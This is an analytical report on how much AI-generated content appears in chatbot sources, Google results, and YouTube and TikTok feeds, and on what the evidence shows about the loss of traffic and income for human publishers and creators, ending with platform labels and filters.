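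AI-generated pages made up 27.8 percent of Copilot's sources, 14.7 percent of Gemini's, 9.4 percent of Perplexity's and 7.3 percent of ChatGPT's. Unlike the overall figure of 16 percent, these rates seem to include untested pages in the total, which is partly why the last three are lower.

The study also reports that 28 percent of the cited websites had at least one AI-generated page among the chatbots' sources. The 16 percent figure is a better guide to what the chatbots rely on, because two thirds of those websites had exactly one such page, and they include Reddit, the Times of India and the US government's archive of medical papers, which are not content farms.

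That share is probably too low. When Allaham and Diakopoulos ran Pangram on 105 articles from seven sites that journalists had identified as AI-written, it missed 31.4 percent. It flagged none of 200 human texts. If it missed the same proportion of the cited pages, the true share would be about 23 percent. Some of the 105 articles may have been written by people, in which case Pangram's true miss rate would be lower.

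Graphite found that 18 percent of the articles cited by ChatGPT and Perplexity were AI-generated, slightly more than the 14 percent in Google's ordinary results. Its questions covered ten mostly commercial subjects, and it counted only articles and lists, where AI text is common.

If AI answers cite AI pages, and publishers use AI answers to write more pages, errors and preferences could circulate. Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* (2026) describes a simulation in which Graphite turned models' answers into articles and fed those back to the models as sources. The models became more likely to recommend the same things, such as the same restaurants in San Francisco. Axios notes that Graphite advises companies on their visibility in AI search, and that the simulation doesn't show the same thing is happening in real search engines. Users also want agreement when a question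 has one right answer.

For now, more of the AI text at the top of Google's results page comes from Google's own summaries than from other people's websites. Out of 100 ordinary searches, about 50 show an AI Overview above the links. In about 16 of the 100, the first link leads to a page that is at least half AI-written, and in about 8 it leads to one with at least 80 percent AI text. Human-written pages still hold most of the links, including most of the first places.

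## How much machine-made video YouTube and TikTok show

Ahrefs could test Google's results in bulk because people who search for the same words get much the same links. YouTube and TikTok feeds have no query and differ for each viewer, so outsiders usually measure them by opening a new account, scrolling and counting. The two best-known figures both come from the video-editing company Kapwing. *AI Slop Report* found that AI slop made up 21 percent of the first 500 clips on a new YouTube account, and *The TikTok AI Slop Report* found 59 percent on a new TikTok account. Other researchers have tested search results instead and mostly found less.

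### The biggest slop channels on YouTube

Kapwing collected its YouTube data in October 2025, but news sites disagree about when it published them. PPC Land's *One third of YouTube Shorts feed now consists of AI-generated slop* gives 28 November 2024, almost a year before Kapwing collected the data. LA School Report, an education news site, gives November 2025. General (2026), in *Over 20% of videos shown to new YouTube users are AI slop*, wrote in early January that the study had come out the month before. The most likely date is 28 November 2025, assuming that PPC Land got only the year wrong and that General relied on later news coverage.

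In the first half of the study, Kapwing's staff looked through the 100 top trending channels in every country and picked out the slop channels by eye. They took each channel's views, subscribers and estimated income from the tracking site Social Blade. Colombo reports in *Make it stop* that 278 of the 15,000 channels, or 1.9 percent, were slop channels, with more than 63 billion views between them. Pakistan's list had 20 slop channels and Egypt's had 14, while the United States had nine and Spain eight.

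One of these channels, South Korea's Three Minutes Wisdom, shows cute pets defeating wild animals and had 2.02 billion views from 140 videos, or about 14 million each. But YouTube Shorts as a whole gets 200 billion views a day, so it reaches 63 billion, Kapwing's total for these channels, in about seven and a half hours. Kapwing made its count before YouTube closed 16 large slop channels in January 2026.

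Kapwing's estimate that the slop channels earn $117 million a year is probably too high. It relies on Social Blade, which has no access to payment data and instead multiplies views by an average rate, about $2 per 1,000 views for the two most-viewed slop channels. Adavia Davis, the sleep-documentary maker, earns between $0.67 and $1.00 per 1,000 views. At his rates the total would be roughly $40 million to $60 million, and less if some of the channels aren't in YouTube's payment programme.

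Kapwing also cites a Guardian analysis, which found that nearly one in ten of the fastest-growing YouTube channels in July 2025 showed only AI-generated content. A fast-growing channel can still have a small audience, so this figure is better evidence of the trend in slop than of how much of it people see.

### One new account and 500 Shorts

In the second half of the study, Kapwing opened a new YouTube account and recorded the first 500 Shorts that YouTube showed it. None of the first 16 were slop, but 104 of the 500 (20.8 percent) were.

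A sample of 500 gives an imprecise answer even if the tester makes no mistakes. If the clips were independent random draws, the usual 95 percent margin of error would be

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = 1.96 × √(0.208 × 0.792 / 500) = 0.036

or 3.6 percentage points, where *p* is the share of slop and *n* the number of clips. The true share for that feed would then lie between about 17 and 24 percent.

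Clips in a feed are not independent, though, because YouTube chooses each one partly from how the viewer reacted to earlier ones. Besides slop, Kapwing counted "brainrot", a looser category of nonsensical, compulsive video, which made up 33 percent of the 500 clips. The first 16 clips contained neither. If every clip had the same 33 percent chance of being brainrot, a run of 16 without any would happen about once in 600 tries (0.67¹⁶), so the mix probably changed as the tester scrolled. An earlier audit of Shorts, by Cakmak and colleagues, found that recommendations drift towards entertainment, which would produce this pattern.

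When similar clips arrive in groups, 500 clips carry less information than 500 independent ones. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the margin of error by √(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ), where *m* is the size of a group and ρ measures how alike its members are, from 0 to 1. Nobody knows *m* or ρ for this feed, but with groups of 10 and a ρ of 0.3, the margin would nearly double to 6.8 points, giving a range of 14 to 28 percent.

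That wider range still describes only one account. Kapwing didn't open a second new account, which might have received 10 percent slop or 40 percent. It also doesn't report the account's country or how long the tester watched each clip. Watching time matters because a tester has to look closely at an odd clip to decide whether AI made it, and the recommendation software may treat the extra seconds as interest and show more similar clips.

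*Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026) has a fuller design. It used accounts set up for users aged 13, 16, 19 and 40 in France, Italy and Sweden to see how much the feed depends on the user.

Kapwing's test shows what YouTube offered a viewer it knew almost nothing about. More than 100 of the 500 clips were slop, so YouTube's systems were not keeping slop away from new viewers in October 2025. The test can't show whether the recommendation software favours slop or just passes on what people upload. Kapwing acknowledges this and says only Google could answer the question.

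Kapwing's test shows much less about people who have used YouTube for years, because its 500 clips cover only the first day or two of using a new account. *SILC* (2026), a study of how to deliver short videos efficiently, collected about six months of viewing history from each of 100 TikTok users, who saw an average of 332 videos a day. At that rate, 500 clips is a day and a half of viewing.

The channel count is another reason to doubt that the test feed was typical. If slop drew 20.8 percent of all Shorts views, it would get about 42 billion views a day. The 278 trending slop channels had 63 billion views in total, so smaller channels would have to supply nearly all of those daily views. YouTube has enough small channels for that, but a lower share among ordinary viewers seems more likely.

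### "20 percent of YouTube" and "more than half"

Kapwing measured what one feed showed, not the supply of videos on YouTube, but many reports turned its result into a claim about the whole site. Marsh (2026), in *More than 20% of YouTube is now AI-generated*, wrote that AI had produced more than 20 percent of uploads, and according to Colombo's headline, 20 percent of YouTube videos were slop.

There are no good figures for how much AI video is on YouTube, but researchers have estimated how much people generate. *Measured from the feed* (2026) adds up the output that six providers report and gets about 6.2 billion videos a year, 3.8 billion of them from xAI's Grok Imagine. People often generate several versions of a clip and post one or none. The same researchers recorded 3.3 million public videos on Sora's own feed in 54 days, equivalent to 22 million a year, before OpenAI closed it. Neither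 number shows how many clips reach YouTube or TikTok.

Another common mistake is to add the percentages for slop and brainrot together. General wrote that "another 33%" of the clips were brainrot, and WERSM's *1 in 5 YouTube Shorts Is Now AI Slop* concluded that low-effort content made up more than half of the feed. That would be 269 clips out of 500, or 54 percent. But Kapwing says that between 21 and 33 percent of YouTube's feed may be slop or brainrot, which makes sense only if the categories overlap. Kapwing's later TikTok report also calls the 104 slop clips "AI brainrot". Search Engine Journal's *YouTube's AI slop problem and how marketers can compete* also treats slop as part of brainrot.

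On that reading, the feed held 165 low-quality clips. AI made 104 of them, and people presumably made the other 61, or more than a third. Some of the AI slop in a feed like this displaces human-made brainrot rather than careful human work.

### 59 percent of a new TikTok feed

Kapwing repeated the test on TikTok in May 2026, and Tubefilter's *Nearly 60% of videos recommended to new TikTok accounts are AI slop* (2026) covered it on 16 June. Of the first 500 clips, 294 (58.8 percent) were AI-generated, including the first. A subheading in Kapwing's report reads "One in Three", which contradicts the report's own count.

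Kapwing says that TikTok shows new users nearly three times as much slop as YouTube. The gap is too large to be explained by chance in a sample of 500 clips, since the margin of error on the TikTok figure is only 4.3 percentage points by the same formula. But each test used one account, and the tests took place seven months apart, during which AI video became better and cheaper. A new YouTube account might therefore also have received much more slop in May 2026 than in October 2025.

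Kapwing defines slop as careless, low-quality material made to farm views or sway opinion, but its staff counted every video with obvious AI-generated visuals, plus low-quality compilations whose scripts and voices clearly came from AI. This rule raises the figure by including carefully made AI animations and lowers it by missing realistic AI clips that fool the coder. The 59 percent is therefore closer to the share of recognisably AI-generated video than to the share of slop. Kapwing doesn't mention a second coder, so readers can't tell how often two people would have agreed.

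Commentators disagree about whether Kapwing's business interests favor human-made or AI-made video. The Next Web's *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* says the company has a commercial interest in human-created content. The Decoder's *One in five YouTube Shorts shown to new users is AI-generated slop* describes it as a maker of AI-powered video tools. Either way, a striking number brings publicity to a company that sells to video makers. According to The Next Web, TikTok has not publicly disputed the findings.

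### TikTok's tag pages

Kapwing also looked beyond the feed. It chose 20 popular categories, took at least three popular tags from each, and coded 10,742 videos featured on the tags' pages. The results varied enormously by subject:

| TikTok category | Share of featured videos coded as AI slop |
|---|---|
| Kids | 57.4% |
| Science and education | 35.0% |
| Health | 33.8% |
| History | 33.5% |
| Fitness | 1.6% |
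| Music | 1.5% |
| Fashion | 1.3% |

AI video does best on subjects that are hard to film, such as the inside of a stomach or a street in ancient Rome, and worst where viewers come for a particular person's body, voice or clothes. A history teacher on TikTok has far more AI competition than a fitness coach does, and a single figure for the whole platform hides that difference.

Kapwing coded 1,147 of the 2,000 videos in its Kids sample as slop, or 57.4 percent. Under #cartoonkids, 97 of the 100 videos were slop, while under #babytok about one in ten were. Kapwing describes 57.4 percent as the share of all TikTok videos aimed at children, but it counted only featured videos under popular tags. Tag pages may exaggerate the share, because mass producers use tags heavily. One counting lesson, with characters copied from *Sesame Street*, had 20 hashtags and about 60 other keywords in its caption,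 so it could appear on many more tag pages than a parent's home video with two tags.

### What YouTube recommends after a children's video

Fairplay reports that 40 percent of videos recommended after preschool shows contain AI-generated content. A New York Times investigation, republished by Lajka as *How generated AI videos are distorting your child's YouTube feed*, found the same share. Over several weeks, reporters watched videos from channels such as CoComelon, *Bluey* and Ms. Rachel in a private browser, then scrolled through the recommended Shorts for 15 minutes at a time. They reviewed more than 1,000 videos.

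The 40 percent figure comes from only one of those sessions, which followed CoComelon's "Wheels on the Bus". More than 40 percent of its clips appeared to have AI-generated visuals. If the session had about 40 clips, the margin of error would be 15 points either way, and larger after accounting for the similarity between neighbouring clips. Lajka gives no percentage for the other sessions, so readers can't tell whether this one was typical.

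Reporters identified AI clips more carefully than Kapwing did. They checked each clip for YouTube's own label and for visual errors, then ran an AI detector as a further check. A private browser with no history is a fairly realistic model of a toddler on a borrowed device, so the session is better evidence of what toddlers see than of what adults see. Lajka's article shows that AI clips for preschoolers are easy to reach from well-known shows, and that many have millions of views.

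### Audits of search results

Stanusch and colleagues audited hashtag searches in three European countries rather than personalised feeds. In June 2025 they opened new accounts that appeared to belong to home users, and collected the search results twice on TikTok and once on Instagram. Two coders then looked only at the images to judge whether each item was AI content, because captions or labels might have given the answer away. After a practice round, they disagreed on about 4 percent of items and settled those by discussion. They counted videos that mixed AI images with ordinary footage as AI content, but not ordinary footage with AI voices.

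Some of the percentages in the audit don't match its own counts. By those counts, 344 of 1,410 TikTok results were AI items (24 percent), as were 19 of 690 Instagram results (3 percent). Only 13 of the 19 were distinct posts. Stanusch and colleagues suggest that Instagram's figure would be higher for Reels, its short videos, because their Instagram results also included photographs.

The share of AI content on TikTok depended heavily on the subject. Depending on the country and date, it made up 18 to 40 percent of results for #history and its translations, and 3 to 17 percent for #health. In Poland, it made up more than half of the results for one hashtag about the pope. The researchers chose these hashtags partly because AI images on the same subjects had already gone viral, so the share in TikTok searches generally is probably below 24 percent. Kapwing's history figure a year later, 33.5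 percent, falls within the range for #history. Its health figure is much higher, which could mean that AI health videos spread quickly or only that the tags differed.

AI videos did not rank consistently higher or lower than other videos in the results. But TikTok users shared them about 1.15 times as often, and engagement can lead TikTok to show a clip to more people.

Viewers often weren't told that a video was made with AI. On TikTok, 58 percent of the AI items in the first collection and 41 percent in the second had neither a label nor a disclosure in the caption. Creators had added all but one of the labels themselves. Labels appeared on 53 percent of clips made entirely with AI, but on only 17 percent of clips that mixed AI with real footage. On Instagram, three of the 13 posts had labels.

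In a later, larger audit, *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) used new accounts to collect 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube at the end of August. They searched for 15 words on sensitive subjects, such as "war", "police" and "climate", and five words about AI itself. In the searches on sensitive subjects, 11 percent of TikTok posts and 5 percent of YouTube Shorts carried an AI label.

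These labels undercount AI video. Three coders hand-checked a random 500 of the posts, and among AI-generated or computer-rendered posts on the sensitive subjects, only 20 to 50 percent had a label or other visible disclosure, depending on the platform. If YouTube's rate lies in that range, its 5 percent corresponds to 10 to 25 percent of Shorts. The same calculation for TikTok gives 22 to 55 percent. The ranges are wide because the hand-coded sample for each platform was small, and they apply only to searches on these subjects.

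The coders also looked for deepfakes, meaning synthetic images or videos that a viewer could take for genuine. They found them in 43 of the 400 posts on sensitive subjects, or 11 percent, and only 14 of the 43 carried a platform label. Among all the deepfakes with view counts, including those from searches about AI, the median was 160,000 views and the average was 8 million. A few clips therefore account for most of the views, which a count of posts doesn't show. The coders marked a post as synthetic only when they saw clear signs, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes.

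Searches for narrower subjects can turn up much less AI video. Search Engine Journal describes a peer-reviewed study of more than 1,000 biomedical education videos on YouTube and TikTok, in which 57, or 5.3 percent, were identifiably AI-generated, compared with 35 percent in Kapwing's science and education category. A search for a particular biomedical topic may turn up lectures, while a popular science tag leads to short, eye-catching animations.

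### Measuring what ordinary viewers see

GPTZero's browser extension flagged about 5 percent of the YouTube posts its users came across in 2026 as AI-generated, the only figure in this area that comes from people's everyday scrolling. GPTZero is mainly a text detector, so the extension may miss an AI-generated video with a human-written title.

A better method might use viewing histories like those behind *SILC*, which record when 100 volunteers saw each of 3.9 million different videos and for how long. Coders could judge a random sample of these viewings by hand, as Stanusch and colleagues did with search results. That would give the AI share of what real people watched, by clips or by minutes. Volunteers might not be typical users, though, and some videos would be missing. The *SILC* researchers could later get details for only 2.65 million of the 3.9 million videos, partly because many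 had been deleted or removed. If AI accounts lose a larger share of their videos to moderation than human creators do, counting only the surviving videos would understate the AI share.

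## Whether human creators lose audience and income

The share of AI-generated clips in a feed doesn't show how much human creators lose. When AI clips make up a fifth of a feed, human creators lose a fifth of their audience only if people watch no more than before and human clips would otherwise have filled all of those places. But total viewing may have grown, and AI clips may have replaced cheaply made videos that people were already producing in bulk. The Decoder describes a Pakistani channel, The AI World, that posts AI-generated clips of floods. Before AI video, the channel drew millions of views with real footage on similar themes, so its AI clips probably took some viewers from the kind of video it used to post.

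Researchers have estimated how much audience human work has lost to AI in Google search and on some image sites, but they apparently haven't done so for video platforms.

### Clicks with and without an AI summary

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* is based on the March 2025 browsing of 900 US adults who let researchers record it. About 18 percent of their 68,879 Google searches produced an AI Overview. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8 percent of visits to pages with a summary and 15 percent of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source inside the summary in only 1 percent of visits. They ended their browsing session after 26 percent of visits to pages with a summary and 16 percent of visits to pages without one.

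These figures alone don't show that the summaries caused the difference. Google shows AI Overviews more often for questions, and someone who asks when the next full moon is may need only a date. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) adjusted the same data for the length and wording of each search and for each person's general tendency to click. Searches with an AI Overview still had roughly half the odds of a click, though the gap narrowed for longer searches. The team says it can't claim cause, because it observed people's searches without running an experiment.

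The researchers also didn't see the pages people saw. They repeated every search in April and assumed Google had shown the same kind of page in March. Where that was wrong, some visits ended up in the wrong group, which would tend to understate the gap between the two groups. Google objected to the study for other reasons, telling PPC Land that it used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset".

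The best-known figure for Google as a whole comes from SparkToro, a marketing software company. *Less than One Third of Google Searches Still Send a Click* (2026) found that 68 percent of US searches ended without a click in the first four months of 2026, up from 60 percent in 2024. The two figures come from different panels of users, and SparkToro calls the comparison "a bit of apples and oranges". The panels give very different results. According to Search Engine Journal, the panel behind the 2024 figure showed 40 percent of US searches sending a click to the open web in June 2026, and another 17 percent sending one to Google's own sites. In SparkToro's newer panel, only 32 percent of searches led to a click of any kind, including clicks on advertisements.

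Searches without clicks were also common long before AI Overviews, at about 45 percent in 2016 and 49 percent in 2019. Google was already showing some answers, such as sports scores, on the results page.

### An experiment that hid the summaries

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested directly whether AI Overviews affect traffic to publishers. For two weeks in January and February 2026, 1,065 Americans who used Chrome on a desktop computer ran a browser extension that changed their Google searches. The extension randomly assigned 396 people to ordinary Google and 374 to a version that removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up. More than 95 percent of people in both groups noticed no change or weren't sure. The remaining 295 people were sent to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search, but so many dropped out or got around the extension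 that Agarwal and Sen treat that group's results as exploratory.

In both groups, Google produced an AI Overview for about 42 percent of searches, and the extension recorded these even when it hid them. The experiment could therefore compare the same kinds of search with and without a summary:

| | Ordinary Google | AI Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Searches that triggered an AI Overview** | | |
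| Clicks to other websites, per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |
| **Searches that didn't** | | |
| Clicks to other websites, per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Searches with no such click | 50% | 47% |

The summaries cut clicks by 38 percent where they appeared. A June 2026 revision put the estimate at 39.8 percent, according to PPC Land. Almost all of the loss came from searches with the summary at the top of the page. When it appeared lower down, people clicked just as often as they did without it. The small differences in the lower half of the table are within the range of chance, as expected, because the extension changed nothing on those pages.

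The loss across all searches is smaller because only 42 percent of them had a summary. Average clicks per search fall from about 0.62 to 0.53, or 16 percent. Some of the lost visits would have gone to AI-written pages, since about a fifth of the pages that rank well in Google are at least half AI-written.

The experiment also gives a rough estimate of how much AI Overviews contributed to the rise of 7.6 percentage points that SparkToro found in the share of searches without a click. Where AI Overviews appeared in the experiment, they raised that share by 18 points. They would account for about 3.6 points of SparkToro's rise if they appear on just over 20 percent of searches, as SparkToro reports, and for all of it if they appear on 42 percent, as in the experiment. The groups of users differ, so this shows only that AI Overviews could plausibly explain about half of the rise or more.

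People may behave differently on phones, where SparkToro assumes two thirds of US searches happen. Two weeks is also too short to show whether people change their habits or whether publishers produce less once visits fall.

### Google's objections

*AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (Reid, 2025), by Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, gives Google's main reply. She wrote that total clicks to websites were "relatively stable" from year to year, and that the average click had become more valuable because fewer people quickly went back to the results. She also wrote that some sites were losing visitors while others gained them.

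Her first claim can be true even if each search produces fewer clicks, provided that people search more. If clicks per search fall by 16 percent, searches have to rise by about 19 percent to keep total clicks the same. In the experiment, people who saw AI Overviews searched no more than people who didn't. Searches could still have grown over several years, or because Google gained users, but Search Engine Journal notes that Google hasn't published the data needed to check this.

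The experiment does not support the second claim. If AI Overviews removed mainly careless clicks, the remaining clicks should have been of higher quality than those in the group without summaries. *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality* (Southern, 2026) reports that the updated experiment found no measurable difference between the groups in how quickly people left a site, how long they stayed or how often they returned to the search.

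Reid's third claim, that some sites gain, has better evidence. Google's rules stop AI Overviews from citing adult communities on the discussion site Reddit, though ordinary search still lists them. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang and Cui, 2026) uses those communities as a comparison group. After AI Overviews arrived, daily comments in Reddit's other communities rose by 12 percent relative to the adult ones. AI Mode, which arrived later, largely erased the gain for posts about personal experience. Comments also measure activity rather than income, and most people who write them earn nothing from it.

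Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, compared about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with their German versions. AI Overviews became standard in the United States in May 2024 but did not reach Germany until 2025. From May to December 2024, search visits to the English articles fell by 5.5 percent relative to the German ones, and a similar comparison with French gave 4.8 percent. The decline amounts to about 100 million visits a month.

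This method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in an unaffected group from the change in an affected one. Anything else that happened only to English readers in mid-2024 would be mistaken for an effect of AI Overviews, and Google disputes the measure of search visits, according to Southern (2026), in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*. The estimate is smaller than the experiment's partly because only about 40 percent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If the whole loss fell on American readers, their visits dropped by about 14 percent, close to the experiment's 16 percent.

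### Visits and income at individual sites

Results for individual sites vary widely. *AI Overviews cut a French site's daily clicks from 750 to 400* (Rijo, 2026) describes five French sites that the search consultant Glenn Gabe tracked as AI Overviews arrived in France. One site lost nearly half its clicks and another's fell from about 80 a day to 25, but two held steady. Southern reports that another site owner opted out of Google's AI features as a test and estimated that they had supplied 21 percent of the site's clicks. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, links inside the AI summaries accounted for only about 8 percent of all clicks.

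Since December 2026, Google has shown site owners how many clicks they get from its AI features. Wilson-Beales (2026) checked a set of publishers' sites in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found* and found that all appeared in AI results more often than before, but the share of appearances that led to a click fell on most. Google's click data can't show whether AI summaries displaced visits, because it doesn't count the people who would have visited without a summary.

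Publishers have lost money as search visits fell, but it's hard to say how much of the loss AI caused. UCLA Anderson Review reports that Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55 percent between April 2022 and April 2025 and the company cut 21 percent of its staff. The traffic decline began two years before AI Overviews became standard, so they can't explain all of it. None of the studies above measured what publishers or writers earned.

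### Video creators

No published study seems to have isolated the effect of AI uploads on human video creators' views or pay. The evidence that they are losing out is mostly testimony. In MPR News (2025), Jason Koebler of 404 Media says the volume of AI slop is crushing other creators, such as artists. The same report features a student who earned $9,000 in one month from AI videos that took an hour or two each to make, but his income doesn't show whether anyone else lost money because of them.

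Falling view counts are also weak evidence that AI content is taking audiences from human creators. In *YouTube views are down (don't panic)*, Geerling reports that views on his channel dropped in 2025 while total watch time and likes held up. He suspected that YouTube had changed how it counts a view. Such a change can still cost a creator money, because sponsors often pay by views, but it has nothing to do with AI. Constantin found that YouTube's enforcement against slop has also hit some human channels, which makes it even harder to tell why a particular channel shrank.

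A better test would compare subjects with a lot of AI video to subjects with little. On TikTok, Kapwing classified about a third of featured history videos as AI slop, but under 2 percent of fitness videos. If AI uploads take viewers from human creators, history channels run by people should have lost views relative to fitness channels run by people. Nobody appears to have run this comparison for video, but researchers have done something very similar for drawings.

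### Illustrators on Pixiv

Pixiv is a Japanese site where people post drawings in the style of anime and manga. In October 2022, the AI writing service NovelAI added an image generator that was unusually good at that style. By November, 22 percent of new illustrations on Pixiv were AI-generated. The share was lower for comics, at 4 percent, because the generator struggled to keep a character consistent from one panel to the next.

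*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) compared illustrators who didn't use AI with comic artists, before and after the release. The illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1 percent relative to the comic artists'. Uploads fell by 14.3 percent among illustrators who linked to a commercial page, such as a paid subscription. Viewers also bookmarked each illustration less often, which matters for income because illustrators use attention on Pixiv to sell subscriptions and commissions.

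Uploads and bookmarks fell further among illustrators who drew characters from series that AI users had flooded with images, such as Pokémon. This points to competition, rather than only a fear that AI companies would train on their work. The most exposed artists also began to draw characters from a wider range of series. Kim and colleagues didn't observe anyone's earnings. Their comparison with comics may understate the effect because comics also faced some AI competition.

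Pixiv resembles a video platform more than a shop does, because people browse free work and creators compete for attention.

### A stock-image marketplace before and after AI

The closest evidence on sales comes from a large marketplace where companies and journalists pay a subscription to use photographs and drawings. In December 2022 it began accepting AI-generated images, but for legal reasons it banned those showing real brands. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) uses the brand images as a comparison group. It treats each of 1,841 search terms as a small market and compares 395 brand terms, such as "Starbucks", with ordinary ones, such as "tennis ball". The data cover about 3.3 million images by 62,000 artists.

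Goldberg presented newer estimates in May 2026, which Kellogg School of Management's *AI & Innovation Speaker Series* (2026) summarises:

| Change after the site admitted AI images | May 2025 estimate | May 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| New images per month | +78% | +136% |
| Active sellers | +88% | +47% |
| Sellers of non-AI images | −23% | −29% |
| Total sales | +39% | +82% |
| Sales of non-AI images | fell substantially | −28% |

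The large changes between the two versions show that the growth estimates depend heavily on the details of the analysis. In both versions, the market grew and human work lost sales.

In the newer version, sales of non-AI images and the number of people selling them fell by almost the same proportion, so average sales per remaining seller hardly changed. Goldberg thinks the sellers who left were mostly weaker. Their departure would normally raise the average, so those who stayed may have lost some sales too. Some of the sellers counted as leaving may have switched to AI, since the site requires a label on any image that used AI at all.

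Buyers did better. They had more images to choose from and bought more. In the newer estimates, the average quality of new images rose by 10 percent. Goldberg and Lam measured quality with a model that predicts from an image whether it would have sold before AI arrived. But the newer work also found that AI images cluster around similar subjects and styles, which limits what they add.

The comparison may overstate the loss in the other markets. A photographer who gives up on tennis balls may start photographing Starbucks cups instead, which would raise human output in the comparison group. The sales figures are also approximate, because Goldberg and Lam could see only whether each image had ever sold.

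The result may not carry over to search or video. The marketplace charges the same price for every image, so AI sellers can't undercut human ones. Staff review each submission for spam, and buyers can filter by the AI label. YouTube and TikTok have weaker labels and no such review, so human creators there could fare worse. Business customers can also buy more pictures when the selection improves, but viewers have limited time to watch more videos. On the other hand, many people watch a video for the person in it, which gives human creators protection that sellers of generic images lack.

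Results differ where prices can change. Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023), in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, studied a Chinese site where customers commission art, after an advanced image generator leaked. Average prices fell 64 percent, orders rose 121 percent and total revenue rose 56 percent, with established artists gaining the most. These totals imply that revenue per order fell about 29 percent, so the 64 percent figure is probably an average across artists rather than orders. Artists as a group earned more, but they had to fill more than twice as many orders. For US artists' jobs in general, Makridis (2025), in *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists*, found early signs of a shift in tasks rather than immediate harm.

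The best-supported form of displacement is the loss of visits to websites when Google puts its own AI summary above the links, and slop doesn't cause that loss. The evidence that AI-generated work takes sales and attention from similar human work is strongest for still images, while for video the effect is only inferred.

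## Labels and filters offered by platforms and search engines

YouTube labels some AI-generated videos, but as of 13 November 2026 viewers still couldn't use the labels to filter their searches or recommendations, according to Oisin (2026) in *YouTube Won't Block AI Content, But You Can Try To Limit It*. TikTok and Pinterest let users ask for less AI content, and some smaller search engines can hide part of it. All these tools work only on content that the company knows or suspects is AI-generated.

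### How a YouTube video gets a label

YouTube has required creators to disclose realistic AI content since March 2024. YouTube's *How we're helping creators disclose altered or synthetic content* (2024) defined this as content that a viewer could easily mistake for a real person, place or event. Creators answer a Yes-or-No question about AI use when they upload a video. YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content* lists four cases that require a Yes:

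- AI makes a real person appear to say or do something they didn't
- AI alters footage of a real event or place
- AI generates a realistic scene that never happened
- AI creates music that is the main focus of the video

Creators don't have to disclose an AI-written script, an AI-made thumbnail or a clone of their own voice. A channel could use ChatGPT to write a history lesson full of invented facts and narrate it in the owner's cloned voice over stock footage, without having to label the video.

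Most of YouTube's AI labels used to appear only in the expanded description. YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* announced two changes in May 2026. The label for realistic AI content moved to directly below the player on long videos and onto the picture on Shorts. YouTube also began to add the label automatically when its systems detect significant photorealistic AI use that the creator hasn't declared.

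Creators who think the detector is wrong can remove the label by changing their answer to No. They can't do this if they made the video with YouTube's own AI tools, if the file's C2PA metadata records that it is fully AI-generated, or if YouTube's staff applied the label after a manual review. Letting creators remove labels protects human creators from the detector's mistakes, but it also lets slop channels remove correct labels. YouTube says that creators who consistently fail to disclose risk a permanent label, removal of their videos or suspension from the Partner Program.

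Animated and clearly unrealistic clips, such as a person riding a unicorn, carry at most a note in the expanded description. The rule is meant to stop viewers from mistaking synthetic footage for real events, but people who dislike slop often object to it even when it couldn't fool them. Many of the AI videos aimed at small children are cartoons, so the prominent label doesn't appear on much of the material that Fairplay complained about.

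A label by itself doesn't change how YouTube recommends a video or whether the video can earn money. Creators therefore lose little by disclosing AI use, but the label doesn't reduce how often viewers see AI content.

### What viewers can do on YouTube

Viewers can press "Not interested" or "Don't recommend channel" on a video. Li and Banks found Reddit users who said they had done so hundreds of times without getting rid of slop. Two experiments from 2022 measured the buttons' effects, but neither looked at AI content.

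Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, ran the larger study. In *Meager and inadequate*, volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to every video. Depending on the volunteer's randomly assigned group, the button sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback or none. Research assistants compared about 40,000 pairs of videos to judge whether YouTube's later recommendations resembled the videos volunteers had rejected. Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* reports 22,722 volunteers.

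*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) used simulated viewers instead. Each of 140 automated accounts watched 40 videos on one of four political or religious topics, then repeated a single action up to 40 times to try to get rid of that topic. The results match Mozilla's for one button but differ sharply for another. The Mozilla percentages below come from Engadget.

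| Action | Unwanted recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Fall in the topic's share of the homepage (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| Dislike | 12% | 30–45%, depending on which videos the account disliked |
| Not interested | 11% | 88% |

The simulated accounts repeatedly rejected the same topic and watched nothing in between. Mozilla's volunteers pressed the button on all kinds of videos and kept using YouTube normally, perhaps watching similar videos elsewhere on the site. The 88 percent figure is therefore closer to what a very persistent viewer could achieve, and the 11 percent figure is closer to the effect of ordinary use. The simulated results also come from small samples. For each topic and action, the researchers collected ten homepage recommendations from each of five accounts, so a fall from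 42 to 2 percent means a drop from 21 videos to one.

The buttons mainly affect the homepage. Liu and colleagues found no significant change in the recommendations beside a playing video, and Mozilla found a weaker effect there. This is consistent with YouTube's statement that "Up next" relies mainly on the video now playing.

In the simulated test, "Don't recommend channel" removed almost all videos from the channels the accounts had rejected, but 16 to 24 percent of homepage recommendations still came from other channels on the same topic. An operator who uploads slop to five channels can therefore lose one and still reach the viewer through the other four.

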